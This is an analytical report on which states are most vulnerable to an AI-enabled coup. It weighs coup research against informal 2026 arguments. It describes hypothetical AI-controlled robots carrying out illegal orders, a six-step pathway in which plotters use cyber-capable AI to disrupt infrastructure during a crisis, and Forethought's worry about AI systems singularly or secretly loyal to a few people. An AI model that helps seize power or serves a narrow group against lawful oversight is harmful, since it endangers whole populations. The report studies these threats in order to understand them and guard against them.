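# Which characteristics make a state vulnerable to an AI-enabled coup

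## What a coup is, how coups succeed and where they happen

A coup d'état, or coup, is an illegal attempt by people inside the state, usually soldiers or officials, to remove the sitting executive. Roughly half of the world's countries have had at least one since 1950, according to *Can We Predict Which Countries Are Most at Risk of a Coup?*, a research project by master's students at the London School of Economics. A traditional coup needs many people, including officers to give orders, soldiers to obey them, and clerks and technicians to turn up for work the next morning. Researchers have begun to ask what happens when AI systems can do much of that work. This would be an AI-enabled coup, of which there is no known case.

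Opinions differ sharply on which states are most vulnerable to an AI-enabled coup. Four characteristics often come up as possible sources of vulnerability: weak state capacity, concentrated digital infrastructure, weak civilian control of the armed forces and political polarisation. Whether any of them matters depends partly on how coups work, and the only coups on record are conventional ones.

### What counts as a coup

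Most quantitative research on coups starts from a dataset by the political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) compares fourteen earlier studies, which disagreed about who can stage a coup, and uses a definition between the narrowest and the broadest. It counts illegal, overt attempts against the chief executive by the military or another elite within the state apparatus, whether or not anyone dies. The definition includes civilian officeholders partly because a politician often starts a coup before the army has decided whether to join. In 1962, for example, Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, attempted a coup and failed because he could not win support throughout the military. A definition restricted to soldiers would exclude cases like his and make coups look more successful than they are.

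The plotters of a coup must come from inside the state, which distinguishes coups from revolutions and civil wars. A revolution comes from the population at large. In South Korea in 1960, students protested and rioted against President Syngman Rhee, who eventually resigned, but nobody within his government had tried to seize power. In a civil war, an organised armed force fights the government from outside. When the FMLN, a guerrilla movement, launched its first major offensive in El Salvador in 1981, its leaders urged soldiers to defect, but no part of the government came to the guerrillas' aid. The distinction is not always clear, because a coup can set off a civil war.

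In a self-coup, a leader already in office illegally seizes extra power, for example by closing the legislature. Kais Saied, the elected president of Tunisia, suspended parliament and dismissed his prime minister in July 2021. According to Journal of Democracy's *News & Updates*, this power grab crushed Tunisian democracy. Backsliding is slower, with an elected government gradually removing the checks on its own power, often by legal means. Hungary after 2010 is the usual example. The governing party there used a two-thirds majority in parliament to adopt a new constitution and rewrite the rules for courts and elections, and nobody could have said on any one day that a coup was under way.

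Coup statistics depend on how a dataset defines a coup. Powell and Thyne exclude self-coups and removed 52 candidate events for that reason. The Cline Center, a research institute at the University of Illinois that maintains a rival dataset, includes them as "auto-coups" and classifies the assault on the US Capitol of 6 January 2021 as an attempted auto-coup.

All examples of AI-enabled coups so far are hypothetical. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought, describes one in which military officials buy AI-controlled robots to replace human soldiers as tension with a rival power rises. Nobody settles whether the robots should put the law or the head of state first when the two conflict, so in some circumstances they carry out illegal orders that could enable a coup. The report focuses on AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development,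 strategic planning and cyber offence. A wider definition is more useful for asking which states are vulnerable. It counts any coup or self-coup that would have failed, or that nobody would have tried, without the work done by AI systems, so it excludes a coup in which officers only used a chatbot to edit their communiqué.

### How a coup succeeds

Plotters rarely command most of the army. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. The question is why those other forces, which are usually much larger, do not intervene.

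Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* draws on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and a dataset of 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000. Its main case is Ghana (Anderson 2016), which has had a long run of coups. Singh argues that officers outside the plot mostly want to know who is going to win. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, someone on the ground can hardly tell whether a coup in progress stands a chance, and choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous.

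Game theorists call this kind of situation a coordination game, meaning one in which each player does best by doing what the others do. A stripped-down version shows why an officer's political opinions may count for little. Suppose he thinks the coup will succeed with probability *p*. Ending up on the winning side is worth *W* to him and ending up on the losing side is worth *L*. He also gets a bonus *b* from siding with the plotters, which is positive if he likes their cause and negative if he dislikes it. He joins them when

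*pW* + (1 − *p*)*L* + *b* > (1 − *p*)*W* + *pL*,

which simplifies to *p* > 1/2 − *b* / 2(*W* − *L*). Take an officer who dislikes the plotters, with *b* = −2. If the gap between winning and losing is 10, he needs to think the coup has a better than 60% chance before he joins. If losing means a firing squad and the gap is 100, then 51% is enough. As the stakes rise he goes with whoever he expects to win, almost regardless of what he thinks of them, and his estimate of *p* depends in turn on what he believes the other officers will do.

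Plotters therefore try to influence *p*. According to Australian Outlook's summary of the argument, successful plotters control what senior officers know and bluff them into believing that most of the army has already defected. Singh calls this "making a fact". It explains why plotters have long sent troops to the broadcasting station. An announcement on state television reaches every barracks at once, and each officer who sees it knows that the others have seen it too. The argument also fits the high correlation between plotters' rank and their success. A chief of staff can summon the other commanders and tell them the matter is settled, while sergeants first have to capture a transmitter to reach them.

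The failed coup attempt on 29 August 2026 in Niger, which was already under a military junta, is a recent test of this account. According to AP (2026), young soldiers angry about worsening militant violence took officers hostage at an air base in the capital's main airport and fired at what the defence minister called "sensitive sites". Ehigiator (2026), in *Gunshots, Explosions Rock Presidential Palace, Airport in Failed Coup*, reported that soldiers blocked access to the presidential palace and to national television, which went off the air for just over an hour, and that the presidential guard drove back an attempt to enter the palace. These are the targets one would expect from Singh's argument. But the guard retook the air base with air and ground support from Russia's Africa Corps, so firepower may have mattered as much as beliefs about who would win.

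That is a general difficulty with the theory. The side that looks like winning is often the side with more guns, so a correlation between success and the appearance of control cannot fully separate the effect of appearances from the effect of firepower. Singh's interviews help because participants could tell him what they had believed while the outcome was still open, although they may have misremembered or been justifying themselves.

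Singh studies what happens once soldiers have moved. Edward Luttwak, a strategist, asked in *Coup d'État: A Practical Handbook* (1969) what sort of state a coup can work in at all, and set out three preconditions. Economic backwardness must confine politics to a small part of the population, so that most people do not react when the leadership changes. The state must be substantially independent, since a foreign power with enough local influence can reverse the result (Niger's rebels faced something similar). The state must also have a political centre worth seizing, meaning a set of offices and places from which the rest of the state takes orders.

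The last of these preconditions matters most for comparing states. In a coup, the plotters capture a small part of the state machinery, and the rest keeps working, now under their control. Where regional barons or militias have their own money and troops, capturing the capital gives the plotters little control over the rest of the country. Somalia in the 1990s had many armed men who wanted power but no functioning central government for them to take over, and a long civil war followed. Luttwak argued from historical cases and practical logic rather than from statistics. His preconditions can also conflict, because a very poor state may have a passive population but, for related reasons, a central government that controls very little.

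### The record since 1950

Coups are hard to count. Powell and Thyne merged the fourteen earlier sources into a list of 2,141 candidate events, checked the doubtful ones against newspaper archives and other accounts, and rejected more than 800. They found no evidence that anything had happened in 171 of these cases. Another 167 involved no overt attempt to take power, and 153 were insurgent fighting. The list excludes plots and rumours because the press often misses them and governments have a motive to invent them. An attempt counts as successful if its perpetrators hold power for at least seven days, a threshold that Powell and Thyne call somewhat arbitrary. The Soviet hardliners who removed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days in 1991 therefore count as having failed.

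Their published list has 457 attempts in 94 states between 1950 and 2010. Of these, 227 succeeded, or 49.7%.

| Region | Attempts, 1950–2010 | Share successful |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 169 | 51.5% |
| Americas | 145 | 48.3% |
| Middle East | 72 | 45.8% |
| Asia | 59 | 55.9% |
| Europe | 12 | 33.3% |

By October 2023 the worldwide total had reached 492, according to *By The Numbers*, a page by the US broadcaster Voice of America that uses Powell and Thyne's data. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026) still put it at more than 490 in July 2026. Powell and Thyne have since tentatively added the attempt in Niger to their data page and announced substantial revisions for the following weeks. Including the events of 2025 and 2026, the total is probably close to 500, but the exact number is uncertain.

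The attempt rate is the chance that somebody tries a coup in a given state in a given year, and the success rate is the chance that an attempted coup works. Across the slightly more than 12,000 country-years since 1950 (a country-year is one country observed for one year), the attempt rate has averaged about 4%, and the success rate has been about a half. The average state therefore has roughly a 2% chance per year of losing its government to a coup. Attempts are spread unevenly, since Bolivia alone accounts for more than twenty and many states have had none.

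The success rate of coups depends on which events are counted. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 1,161 events between 1945 and early 2026: 472 realised coups, 408 attempts and 281 conspiracies. Without the conspiracies, 54% succeeded, but that rate mostly describes people who already thought their chances were good enough to try. Including the conspiracies lowers the share to 41%, and even that must be too high, because plots that were abandoned and kept secret never reach any dataset.

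Coup attempts have become much less common. Powell and Thyne found a peak in the mid-1960s, with twelve successful coups in each of 1963 and 1966, then smaller peaks in the mid-1970s and early 1990s and a clear overall decline. There were about seven and a half attempts a year from 1950 to 2010. The 2023 total is about 35 higher than the 2010 total, which implies fewer than three attempts a year since then, though later corrections to the list make this comparison slightly less exact. The success rate, however, rose after 2003, and twelve of the eighteen attempts between then and the end of 2010 succeeded.

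A new wave of coups began in 2020. Noon Post, citing the same dataset, reports an average of one successful coup a year worldwide in the decade before 2021, and five in 2021, four in Africa and one in Myanmar. Index on Censorship reports that Powell counted thirteen attempts in Africa from 2021 to 2023. Eight succeeded, in Chad, Mali, Guinea, Sudan, Niger, Gabon and twice in Burkina Faso. DW's *How Africa can halt the 'new wave' of coups* (2025) describes two coups and one foiled coup within eight weeks in late 2025, in Madagascar, Guinea-Bissau and Benin. Including palace coups, the Council on Foreign Relations counted eleven successful military takeovers in Africa since 2020, eight of them in West Africa.

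It is debatable whether this amounts to a return of the coup. Singh, writing in the Journal of Democracy in late 2022, argued that it did not, but worried that norms against coups were starting to erode. Global figures give him some support, since eleven African takeovers in more than five years is fewer than the whole world saw in 1963 alone. But the recent takeovers cluster in and around the Sahel, so the global comparison understates the risk there.

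Recent events also show how much judgement goes into coding coups. AP called the fighting in Niger an apparent mutiny, while the coup scholar Salah Ben Hammou, in allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026), treated it as an attempt to seize power. In Guinea-Bissau, according to allAfrica's *Guinée Bissau* (2026), President Umaro Sissoco Embaló announced his own overthrow on 26 November 2025, and the army then stopped the publication of election results. The opposition suspected him of staging the coup to avoid defeat, which would make it closer to a self-coup. He has always denied this, and the officers have since purged his associates from the army and the administration, which would be surprising if they had been his accomplices.

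### What predicts a coup, and how well

The classic statistical result is that poor countries face a much higher risk of coups. John Londregan and Keith Poole reported it in *Poverty, the Coup Trap, and the Seizure of Executive Power* (1990), along with evidence that a coup makes further coups more likely, which is the "coup trap" of the title. They modelled coups and economic growth jointly because a coup may damage an economy as well as result from a weak one. Powell and Thyne point out that the study relied on an older count of irregular transfers of power, whose compilers said that it did not match the classical definition of a coup. Some of the seizures behind the estimate may therefore not have been coups.

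By the 2010s, researchers had proposed dozens of causes of coups, each supported by a regression. Martin Gassebner, Jerg Gutmann and Stefan Voigt tested these causes in *When to Expect a Coup d'État?* (2016) using extreme bounds analysis. This method takes one proposed cause at a time and re-estimates its effect with many combinations of the other causes as controls. A cause passes if its effect keeps the same sign and remains statistically distinguishable from zero in nearly all of the estimates. Most of the proposed causes failed this test, but slow economic growth, earlier coups and other forms of political violence passed.

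The LSE students took a more predictive approach, using data on 150 countries from 1980 to 2024. One of their models estimates how much each variable contributes to a country's risk score, and the other finds the past cases that a country most resembles. Military influence in government was the strongest predictor, more than six times as important as the next variable. A coup within the past five years was associated with a predicted risk about ten percentage points higher. Declining electoral democracy also raised the risk, especially in hybrid regimes, which hold elections but rig them or ignore their results. Unexpectedly, stronger judicial constraints on the executive were associated with higher risk. The students suggest that rulers in such places use the courts as weapons, though an unexpected association in a model with many overlapping variables can also be an artefact.

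The large figure for military influence measures how much the variable helps the model to predict coups, which is different from how much a country would gain by removing soldiers from government. The relationship is also partly circular, since soldiers often have influence in government because an earlier coup put them there. Still, the finding agrees with what we would expect from Singh and Luttwak, since people already close to the centre of power need to do less to seize it.

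The studies seem to disagree about the economy. The LSE students found that growth, inflation and poverty were weak predictors on their own, but poverty is Londregan and Poole's main result, and slow growth held up in the test by Gassebner and his colleagues. This is partly because a real and stable effect can still add little to a forecast, and partly because poverty may affect coups through other variables. A government that runs out of money cannot pay its officers and its institutions decay, so poverty will add little to a model that already measures military influence and institutional decay. The students interpret their results in roughly this way.

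None of this predicts when a coup will happen. The United Nations Development Programme's study of the 2025 events in Africa (UNDP 2026) separates root causes, proximate dynamics and immediate triggers, and the statistical models deal almost entirely with root causes. The LSE project succeeded with Burkina Faso in 2022, where nine of the ten most similar past cases had gone on to have coups. It missed the assault on the US Capitol and the January 2023 storming of government buildings in Brazil. The students say that a model of structural conditions cannot pick up crises that grow out of political rhetoric and the erosion of electoral norms. They publish no overall accuracy figure alongside these cases, so it is hard to say how typical the cases are.

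The students' model gave Haiti a score of about 0.3 in 2024. They call this relatively low, but it was 1.57 standard deviations above Haiti's own average, and they report a coup weeks later. About 4% of country-years see a coup attempt, so 0.3 would be very high as a yearly probability, and the scores cannot be yearly probabilities in the ordinary sense. If the coup they mean is the fall of Prime Minister Ariel Henry, whom armed gangs pushed into announcing his resignation in March 2024, Powell and Thyne's definition would exclude it, because gangs are not part of the state.

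Coup attempts are so rare that even a much better model would mostly raise false alarms. If a model flagged 80% of the country-years with a coup attempt and wrongly flagged only 10% of those without one, three in four of its warnings would be wrong. Out of 1,000 country-years, about 40 contain an attempt. The model would catch 32 of them and raise 96 false alarms among the other 960. Models of this kind can narrow down where to look, which is about what the LSE students claim for theirs.

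### Rich, established democracies

Europe accounts for twelve of the 457 coup attempts up to 2010, and according to the LSE project more than 90% of coups have happened under non-democracies. That percentage somewhat overstates how much democracy protects against coups, because most states were not democratic for much of the period. Still, few cases come to mind in richer countries, and two of them, the generals' revolt against de Gaulle in 1961 and the attempt in Spain in 1981, failed. The LSE students offer two reasons for this pattern. Officers have less cause to remove a leader by force where citizens can vote him out, and a government that takes power by coup risks sanctions, suspended aid and diplomatic isolation.

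There is less data on self-coups, which Powell and Thyne do not count. The two most prominent recent episodes in rich democracies, in Washington in 2021 and in South Korea in December 2024, when the president declared martial law, were both closer to self-coups, and both failed. Forethought accepts that coups have traditionally been rare in stable democracies but argues that advanced AI could make them possible there. Judging which states are vulnerable therefore requires knowing whether the conditions that made coups rare in these democracies would still stop plotters who need far fewer people.

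## Two views on countries that buy AI from abroad: modernised democracies or poor states

Only a few countries, chiefly the United States and China, build frontier AI, the most capable AI systems at a given time. The rest buy it from abroad or do without. In 2026 two opposing arguments circulated about which of these other countries are most at risk of an AI-enabled coup. One is that the risk may be greatest in modernised mid-tier democracies, which have competitive elections, middle or high incomes and largely digital government. The other is that it will be greatest in developing countries with weak institutions. Both arguments are informal, and neither rests on statistics about coups.

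### Disruption during a crisis

The first argument comes from *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?*, a May 2026 post by callumzc on the online forum LessWrong. The post considers what had changed since the American company Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It builds on Forethought's work and discusses the danger that a few people might have exclusive access to very capable AI.

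The central idea is the "minimum viable coalition", the smallest group that could cause politically useful disruption. Breaking into several important systems at about the same time has usually taken a team of skilled people. If a model does most of the technical work, a few people with modest skills may manage it. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, but callumzc expects competitors' models, and eventually openly available ones, to catch up. The proposed route to power, the disruption pathway, has six steps:

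1. A small group gets privileged or early access to AI with advanced cyber capabilities.
2. It uses the AI to look for weaknesses in politically important infrastructure.
3. It times the disruption to coincide with a crisis, such as a disputed election or succession.
4. The disruption damages public trust and makes it harder for institutions to coordinate.
5. The group uses existing contacts in politics, the bureaucracy or the security services to claim authority or entrench its control.
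6. Defenders struggle to respond, because some lack the tools, some cannot see what is happening, and they coordinate badly.

Forethought's own hacking scenario needs armed forces that already rely on autonomous weapons. The disruption pathway could happen sooner because it needs only the kind of computer systems most governments already run.

Singh's account of coups, in which officers outside the plot join whichever side they expect to win, applies to the fourth step of the pathway. An outage could stop a government from telling its barracks and its public that it is still in charge, but they would not learn from the outage who had taken over. Plotters who captured a television station silenced the government and could also broadcast their own message. Hackers would still need people with recognised authority to step forward, and a tool for finding software flaws cannot supply them.

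According to callumzc, Mythos changes the plausibility of the first three steps. The chance that the whole pathway works is the chance of completing those three, multiplied by the chance of completing the rest once they are done. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of completing the rest is 2%. If better AI raises the chance of completing the first three from 1% to 50%, the overall chance rises fiftyfold, from 0.02% to 1%, but no further improvement in hacking can raise it above 2%. Any comparison between states therefore depends heavily on the chance of completing the later steps, which is mostly a matter of politics and loyalty.

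A reader who claimed some hacking experience raised a related objection in a comment on the post. The reader wrote that motivated people in their twenties can already break into uncomfortably important systems with ordinary tools, and that the exploit itself is rarely the decisive part. If so, a shortage of hacking skill is not what has prevented coups in digital democracies. AI could still make a difference if a plot required many systems to fail on a chosen day, which is much harder than breaking into one with no deadline.

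### Four characteristics of a vulnerable state

A few days later, in *boygirlseating's Shortform*, a thread for brief posts, callumzc listed four characteristics that might make a state particularly vulnerable and gave a reason for each.

A state with weak capacity, meaning little ability to carry out decisions in areas such as taxing, policing and dealing with emergencies, has fewer resources for responding to a coordinated attack. Concentrated digital infrastructure also makes a state vulnerable, because attackers need to hit fewer targets if essential services depend on a small number of sites, systems or suppliers, possibly foreign ones. Where civilian control of the armed forces is weak, soldiers do not reliably accept the authority of lawful civilian leaders, and plotters can exploit existing splits. High political polarisation and instability give plotters further tensions to exploit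 and make the country more likely to be in crisis when they are ready.

These characteristics fit the disruption pathway fairly well. Concentrated infrastructure makes the second step easier, and polarisation makes the third and fourth easier. Weak civilian control matters most at the fifth step, and weak state capacity at the sixth.

The post then suggests that modernised mid-tier democracies could be more at risk than failed states, whose central governments do not control most of their territory or deliver basic services. callumzc called this comparison an "initial sense", described the list as "quick takes" and asked for characteristics with better evidence. callumzc was also not entirely consistent. When a reader of the earlier post suggested that the first AI-enabled takeovers might happen in "rogue countries", callumzc agreed and offered a version of the list without polarisation.

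The suggestion also does not follow from the list alone. Weak state capacity, weak control of the armed forces and political instability are typical of failed states. Only concentrated digital infrastructure points towards modernised democracies, and even that is debatable, since a poor country may have a single data centre or one cable to the outside world. If the four characteristics simply add up, failed states are more vulnerable. The suggestion is more plausible if the disruption pathway requires a digital target, because a state that runs on paper and personal connections would then not be vulnerable to it, however weak it was otherwise.

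### The case for modernised democracies

There is a reasonable case for the comparison, though Callumzc did not develop it much further. In a modernised democracy, pensions, taxes, identity checks and payments may all run through government computer systems, and a stoppage affects nearly everyone within days. Somalia in the 1990s had hardly any government services to switch off. People who receive little from the state have little reason to notice when it stops working, and even less reason to blame whoever is in office.

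Modernised democracies also have more working political institutions to disrupt. Elections decide who governs, courts can overrule ministers, and officials normally follow the orders of whoever lawfully holds office. This resembles Luttwak's idea of a political centre worth seizing, and it means a dispute over who lawfully holds office can affect the whole country at once. In December 2024 Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election amid allegations of online manipulation. Nobody used the annulment to stage a coup, and how much AI contributed to the alleged manipulation is unclear. Still, Romanians argued for several months about whether the court had protected their democracy or interfered with it, and the third step of the pathway requires a dispute of this kind.

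Forethought argues that exclusive access to advanced AI could help plotters with political strategy, propaganda and the search for legal vulnerabilities in constitutional safeguards. A clever reading of an emergency-powers clause is much more useful to plotters where judges and officers take the constitution seriously than where armed groups ignore it.

The remaining part of the case concerns defence. Models that find flaws for attackers can also find them for the people who repair them, so it matters who gets the models first. callumzc expected vulnerable mid-tier states to be left out of arrangements like Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Mythos. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) partly supports this. At the start of June 2026, access to the strongest cyber models was largely limited to American companies and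 agencies, the British government's AI Security Institute and some unnamed organisations, and had been offered to the European Union. The rest of the world had no access, and Chatham House describes concern that most governments and central banks could come to depend on American firms for their cybersecurity.

The exception for the European Union matters because many modernised mid-tier democracies are members, and some of them may get help through Brussels that Brazil or Malaysia would not. In a comment under the May post, callumzc offered to "guarantee" that the governments of the most vulnerable states had no relationship with frontier AI companies, which goes well beyond the evidence. Lacking early access is a problem for poor and failed states too, so it isn't evidence that modernised democracies are more vulnerable than they are. The argument that modernised democracies are more vulnerable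 depends on the earlier point that they have more systems to defend.

Some evidence suggests that large digital disruptions do not by themselves threaten a government. In May 2017, according to Chatham House, a computer worm infected over 200,000 systems worldwide and disrupted hospitals across England. Britain's general election still went ahead less than four weeks later, and the attack set off no dispute over who governed the country. However, the worm's makers were not trying to take power, and Britain is a long-established democracy with a well-controlled army, so a more polarised country might have coped less well.

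Disruption could also strengthen the government that the plotters want to remove. Emergencies tend to increase the authority of whoever holds office, and many constitutions give the executive extra powers during them. A group outside government that caused a national outage might give the president a reason to deploy the army. The pathway therefore seems to suit a self-coup better than a coup against the government, since a leader who wanted an excuse for emergency rule would already have the contacts and formal authority that the fifth step requires.

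### The case for developing countries

The rival argument starts with the suppliers of AI. A company that builds frontier AI answers mainly to the laws, courts and voters of its home country. It could meet every legal and political standard there and still provide a system that helps somebody seize power elsewhere. One example offered is Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War over mass surveillance, in which the company insisted on protection for Americans but not for people abroad.

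On this view, a foreign government or company might also help a small local group take power in exchange for promises of minerals, market access, military bases or a friendly vote in international bodies. The people of the target country would have few means of stopping the deal, and a government that had already built its administration and army around foreign models could not easily replace them. Methods of surveillance and political control would also be tried out first in developing countries, where checks are weakest, and then spread to richer countries, eventually including those that built the AI.

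The claim about borders is partly right. Legal liability, regulators and hostile newspapers constrain a supplier more in its home country than abroad. But some safeguards are part of the model. A model trained to refuse requests for help with a coup will normally refuse them wherever the user lives. The greater worry is a system that a supplier adapts for a foreign government, or one that the buyer can modify without supervision. Developing countries could also end up with a less careful supplier, since they can buy from more than one country.

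Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) give the most detailed account of weak local checks, in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, published by the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. They discuss future systems that can do economically valuable work at least as well as people, which they expect within five to ten years. They argue that the effects will be worst in countries with weak state institutions, recurring armed conflict and high trust in technology.

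Abungu and colleagues describe several checks that might fail in the Global South. Many countries there have no data-protection law, and many others struggle to apply theirs. Civil society groups are often short of money or under government influence. Courts, where citizens would normally challenge abuses, are often corrupt. The paper also cites surveys in which people in Brazil, China, India and South Africa expressed more trust in AI than people in richer countries. That trust could make them easier to manipulate, although people who say they trust AI in a survey would not necessarily obey a fabricated broadcast.

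The same paper gives some support to the argument about foreign sponsors. It argues that even if armed groups in poor countries lack the computing power and knowledge to use advanced AI weapons, outsiders can supply them. Iran, Russia and the United Arab Emirates have been accused of sending drones and other weapons to the warring sides in Sudan. Smuggling, adapted commercial products and falling prices can also help such groups overcome these limits. These examples come from civil wars, though, and arming a faction for a long war is rather different from helping a few officers take over a functioning state.

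A country with few electrical engineers may also take much longer to restore its power grid after an attack, according to *Will AI resilience protect developing nations?*, a post on AI governance. The post describes a hypothetical new government facing insurgents who use a foreign model to produce disinformation in hundreds of local languages. The government has no contacts at the technology companies that could help stop it. The post, which calls its claims tentative, also considers whether poor countries could simply copy or buy the necessary defences. It concludes that most of these defences depend on institutions that are hard to build quickly, and that buying protection would make the countries more dependent on the seller.

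The post adds the qualification that some places may have such low technical literacy that almost nobody there can misuse a powerful model, even though these places would be extremely vulnerable to an attack. Applied to coups, this means weak institutions do not help local plotters who cannot operate the tools, unless a foreign sponsor does it for them.

### Guatemala, Uganda and Zambia

The developing-countries argument relies on two precedents. The first is the United Fruit Company, an American banana producer, in Guatemala. By the early 1950s it owned more than 550,000 acres there, largely thanks to deals with earlier dictatorships, according to Christian Ethics Today's *Before Venezuela's Oil, There Were Guatemala's Bananas*, by a historian of the period. When an elected government passed a labour law, the company refused to obey it, according to Visualizing the Americas, a University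 of Toronto website. President Jacobo Árbenz went further with Decree 900, a land reform meant to give uncultivated land to poor peasants. United Fruit objected to the $600,000 it was offered in compensation, which was based on the low values the company had itself declared to avoid tax. In 1954 the United States organised a covert operation that overthrew Árbenz.

Historians disagree about how far United Fruit was responsible for the coup in Guatemala. EBSCO's *United Fruit Company Instigates a Coup in Guatemala* blames the company in its title, but the entry describes a US government operation and mentions fear of communism as well as business interests. The Foreign Service Journal (2004) notes that the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, and his brother Allen, the CIA director, both owned stock in the company. It also cites Stephen Kinzer and Stephen Schlesinger's *Bitter Fruit* (1982),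 which argues that United Fruit played a decisive part in persuading the US government to act. The journal adds that there is no proof the company helped organise or carry out the coup. Other historians give more weight to anti-communism or to divisions within Guatemala.

A company with large privileges abroad had influential friends at home, and its home government was willing to overthrow a foreign leader for reasons that at least overlapped with the company's interests. The case therefore supports a narrower claim than that a foreign company can stage a coup. The invading exiles were a small force, but much of the Guatemalan army would not fight them, and Árbenz resigned. In Singh's terms, officers who believe that a great power stands behind a plot will think it more likely to succeed.

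The second precedent is more recent. In August 2019, the Wall Street Journal investigation *Huawei Technicians Helped African Governments Spy on Political Opponents* (Parkinson, Bariyo and Chin, 2019) reported that employees of the Chinese telecommunications company had assisted the governments of Uganda and Zambia. DW's *Huawei, Africa and the global reach of surveillance tech* (2019) says they allegedly helped the Ugandan authorities hack the WhatsApp and Skype accounts of Bobi Wine, a popular musician and opposition politician. Israel Defense's *Huawei Employees Helped African Governments Spy on Opponents* adds that the authorities reportedly used the information to block planned rallies and arrest Wine and dozens of his supporters. In Zambia, the targets were bloggers who ran a pro-opposition news site.

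Huawei and both governments denied the allegations, according to SecurityWeek's *Uganda, Zambia Deny Huawei Helped Spy on Political Opponents*. The allegation about Zambia has some independent support. The China Project's *Huawei helps African governments spy on opponents* (2019) cites a Facebook post in which Zambia's ruling party said police working with Huawei's experts had tracked down anti-government bloggers. The investigation found no evidence of spying for Beijing. It also did not find that Huawei itself knew what its employees were doing, according to SiliconANGLE's *Huawei employees allegedly helped African governments spy on opponents* (2019).

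Even if every allegation is true, these were sitting governments watching their opponents, which is repression and perhaps democratic backsliding, but not a coup. The help came mostly from technicians rather than AI. Uganda's president, Yoweri Museveni, won the next election against Wine in 2021, while Zambia's ruling party lost power in an election the same year. The episode is also a poor example of domestic protections failing to apply abroad, because the Chinese state monitors its own citizens heavily. It does make it plausible that a supplier's staff could help a foreign client against its domestic opponents without orders from headquarters.

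Abungu and colleagues are also mainly concerned that authoritarian governments will use constant automated surveillance, fabricated videos of opponents and AI-controlled weapons against protesters to make themselves harder to remove. They suggest that a ruler might prefer AI to people partly because, if he can control it, it is less likely to disobey or overthrow him. That would make a self-coup easier but an ordinary coup harder, since ordinary coups depend on disloyal subordinates. Their paper therefore supports the view that entrenched rule is a danger in the Global South, but only indirectly supports the claim that coups will happen there first.

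### Where the two views part

The two views differ mainly on what makes a state easy to take over. The first is that dependence on digital systems makes a state vulnerable because it gives a small group something to disrupt. The second is that a state is vulnerable when the courts, parties, newspapers and officials that would otherwise resist are weak. Estonia has one of the most digital governments in the world but strong institutions, so under the second view it would rank among the less vulnerable states. Chad's government has already changed hands irregularly this decade, but it is much less digital, so under the first view AI would be of little use in a coup there.

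Chad also shows why the word "first" in the second view has to be read carefully. Most conventional coups happen in poor countries, so officers in one of them may well be the first to use AI in some part of a plot. But the coup would count as AI-enabled only if it depended on the AI. Where a few battalions can already take the capital, AI would add less. It could make a larger difference in a country where conventional plotters have no real prospect of success, even if that country's total risk of a coup remained much lower.

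Many countries fall between these two examples. Modern Diplomacy's *Caught in the AI crossfire* (2026) warns that Brazil, South Africa and Indonesia could become testing grounds or surveillance customers for other countries' AI strategies. This warning is close to the argument about developing countries, but all three are middle-income countries that hold competitive elections and deliver many services digitally. In the paper by Abungu and colleagues, the Global South covers more than 130 countries, and *Will AI resilience protect developing nations?* itself warns against treating India and the Democratic Republic of Congo as similar cases.

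Countries can also move between the categories quickly. Abungu and colleagues note that less than 1% of Myanmar's population had internet access in 2011 and about 44% had it by 2020. The army seized power there the following year, by conventional means. A country that digitises at that speed may develop the dependence that worries callumzc well before it has independent courts or a loyal army, and it would then be vulnerable on both views. In much of Africa this has not yet happened. Tombe and Kilungu (2026), in *Priorities for Africa*, describe the continent as more exposed to AI's harms and short of infrastructure. That shortage worsens most harms, but it may protect against the disruption pathway.

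The views also differ about who the plotters are. In Callumzc's view, they could be any small group with access to the technology, but they need their own contacts inside the state to claim power. In the developing-countries argument, the plotters get help from abroad. Some versions have a foreign government or company taking control directly, but that would be conquest or foreign domination rather than a coup. The argument is relevant here only when a foreign sponsor supplies AI, money or expertise to a local faction.

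Foreign involvement does not always favour the plotters, as the failed attempt in Niger showed. A supplier that can switch off a government's AI can presumably switch off a usurper's too. Chatham House says countries might seek protection by aligning with the United States or China, but warns that this would not guarantee access to the most advanced models in a crisis. A government that depended on one foreign company would therefore be safer only while that company, and the state it answers to, wanted it to stay in power.

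## The view that countries building frontier AI are most exposed

The arguments about modernised democracies and developing countries concern states that buy their AI from abroad. The countries building frontier AI may instead be the most exposed, since plotters there could include the people who control it. The main source for this view is Forethought's 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, who think the leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup. They do not rank countries, so readers have to infer a ranking from their argument.

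The argument concerns AI much more capable than the systems available in April 2025, which the three judged could not help much with a coup. They assume systems that outperform top human experts, can control robots good enough to replace soldiers, and need no more computation than a human brain to do the same work.

The number of AI workers one company could run depends on how much computation each one needs. Forethought uses an estimate that the largest AI company will have about 10²³ operations per second by 2030. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, so if each AI worker needed as much computation as a brain, the company could run between a million and ten billion copies. Since AI can work around the clock, that is equivalent to between 5 million and 50 billion human workers. The worldwide research and development workforce is equivalent to about 20 million full-time workers,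 so the low estimate is a quarter of that workforce and the high one is several times the human population. Forethought finds the upper end more plausible.

How exposed a country would be to AI of this kind is a separate question from how exposed it is to current systems, such as the hacking models that the disruption pathway relies on.

### Loyalty and access

Forethought identifies singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access as three risk factors. Singular loyalty means that AI systems obey one person or a small group. Even dictators need soldiers to follow orders and officials to carry out policy, and some of these people may refuse. A leader who replaced them with singularly loyal AI would no longer have to worry about refusals.

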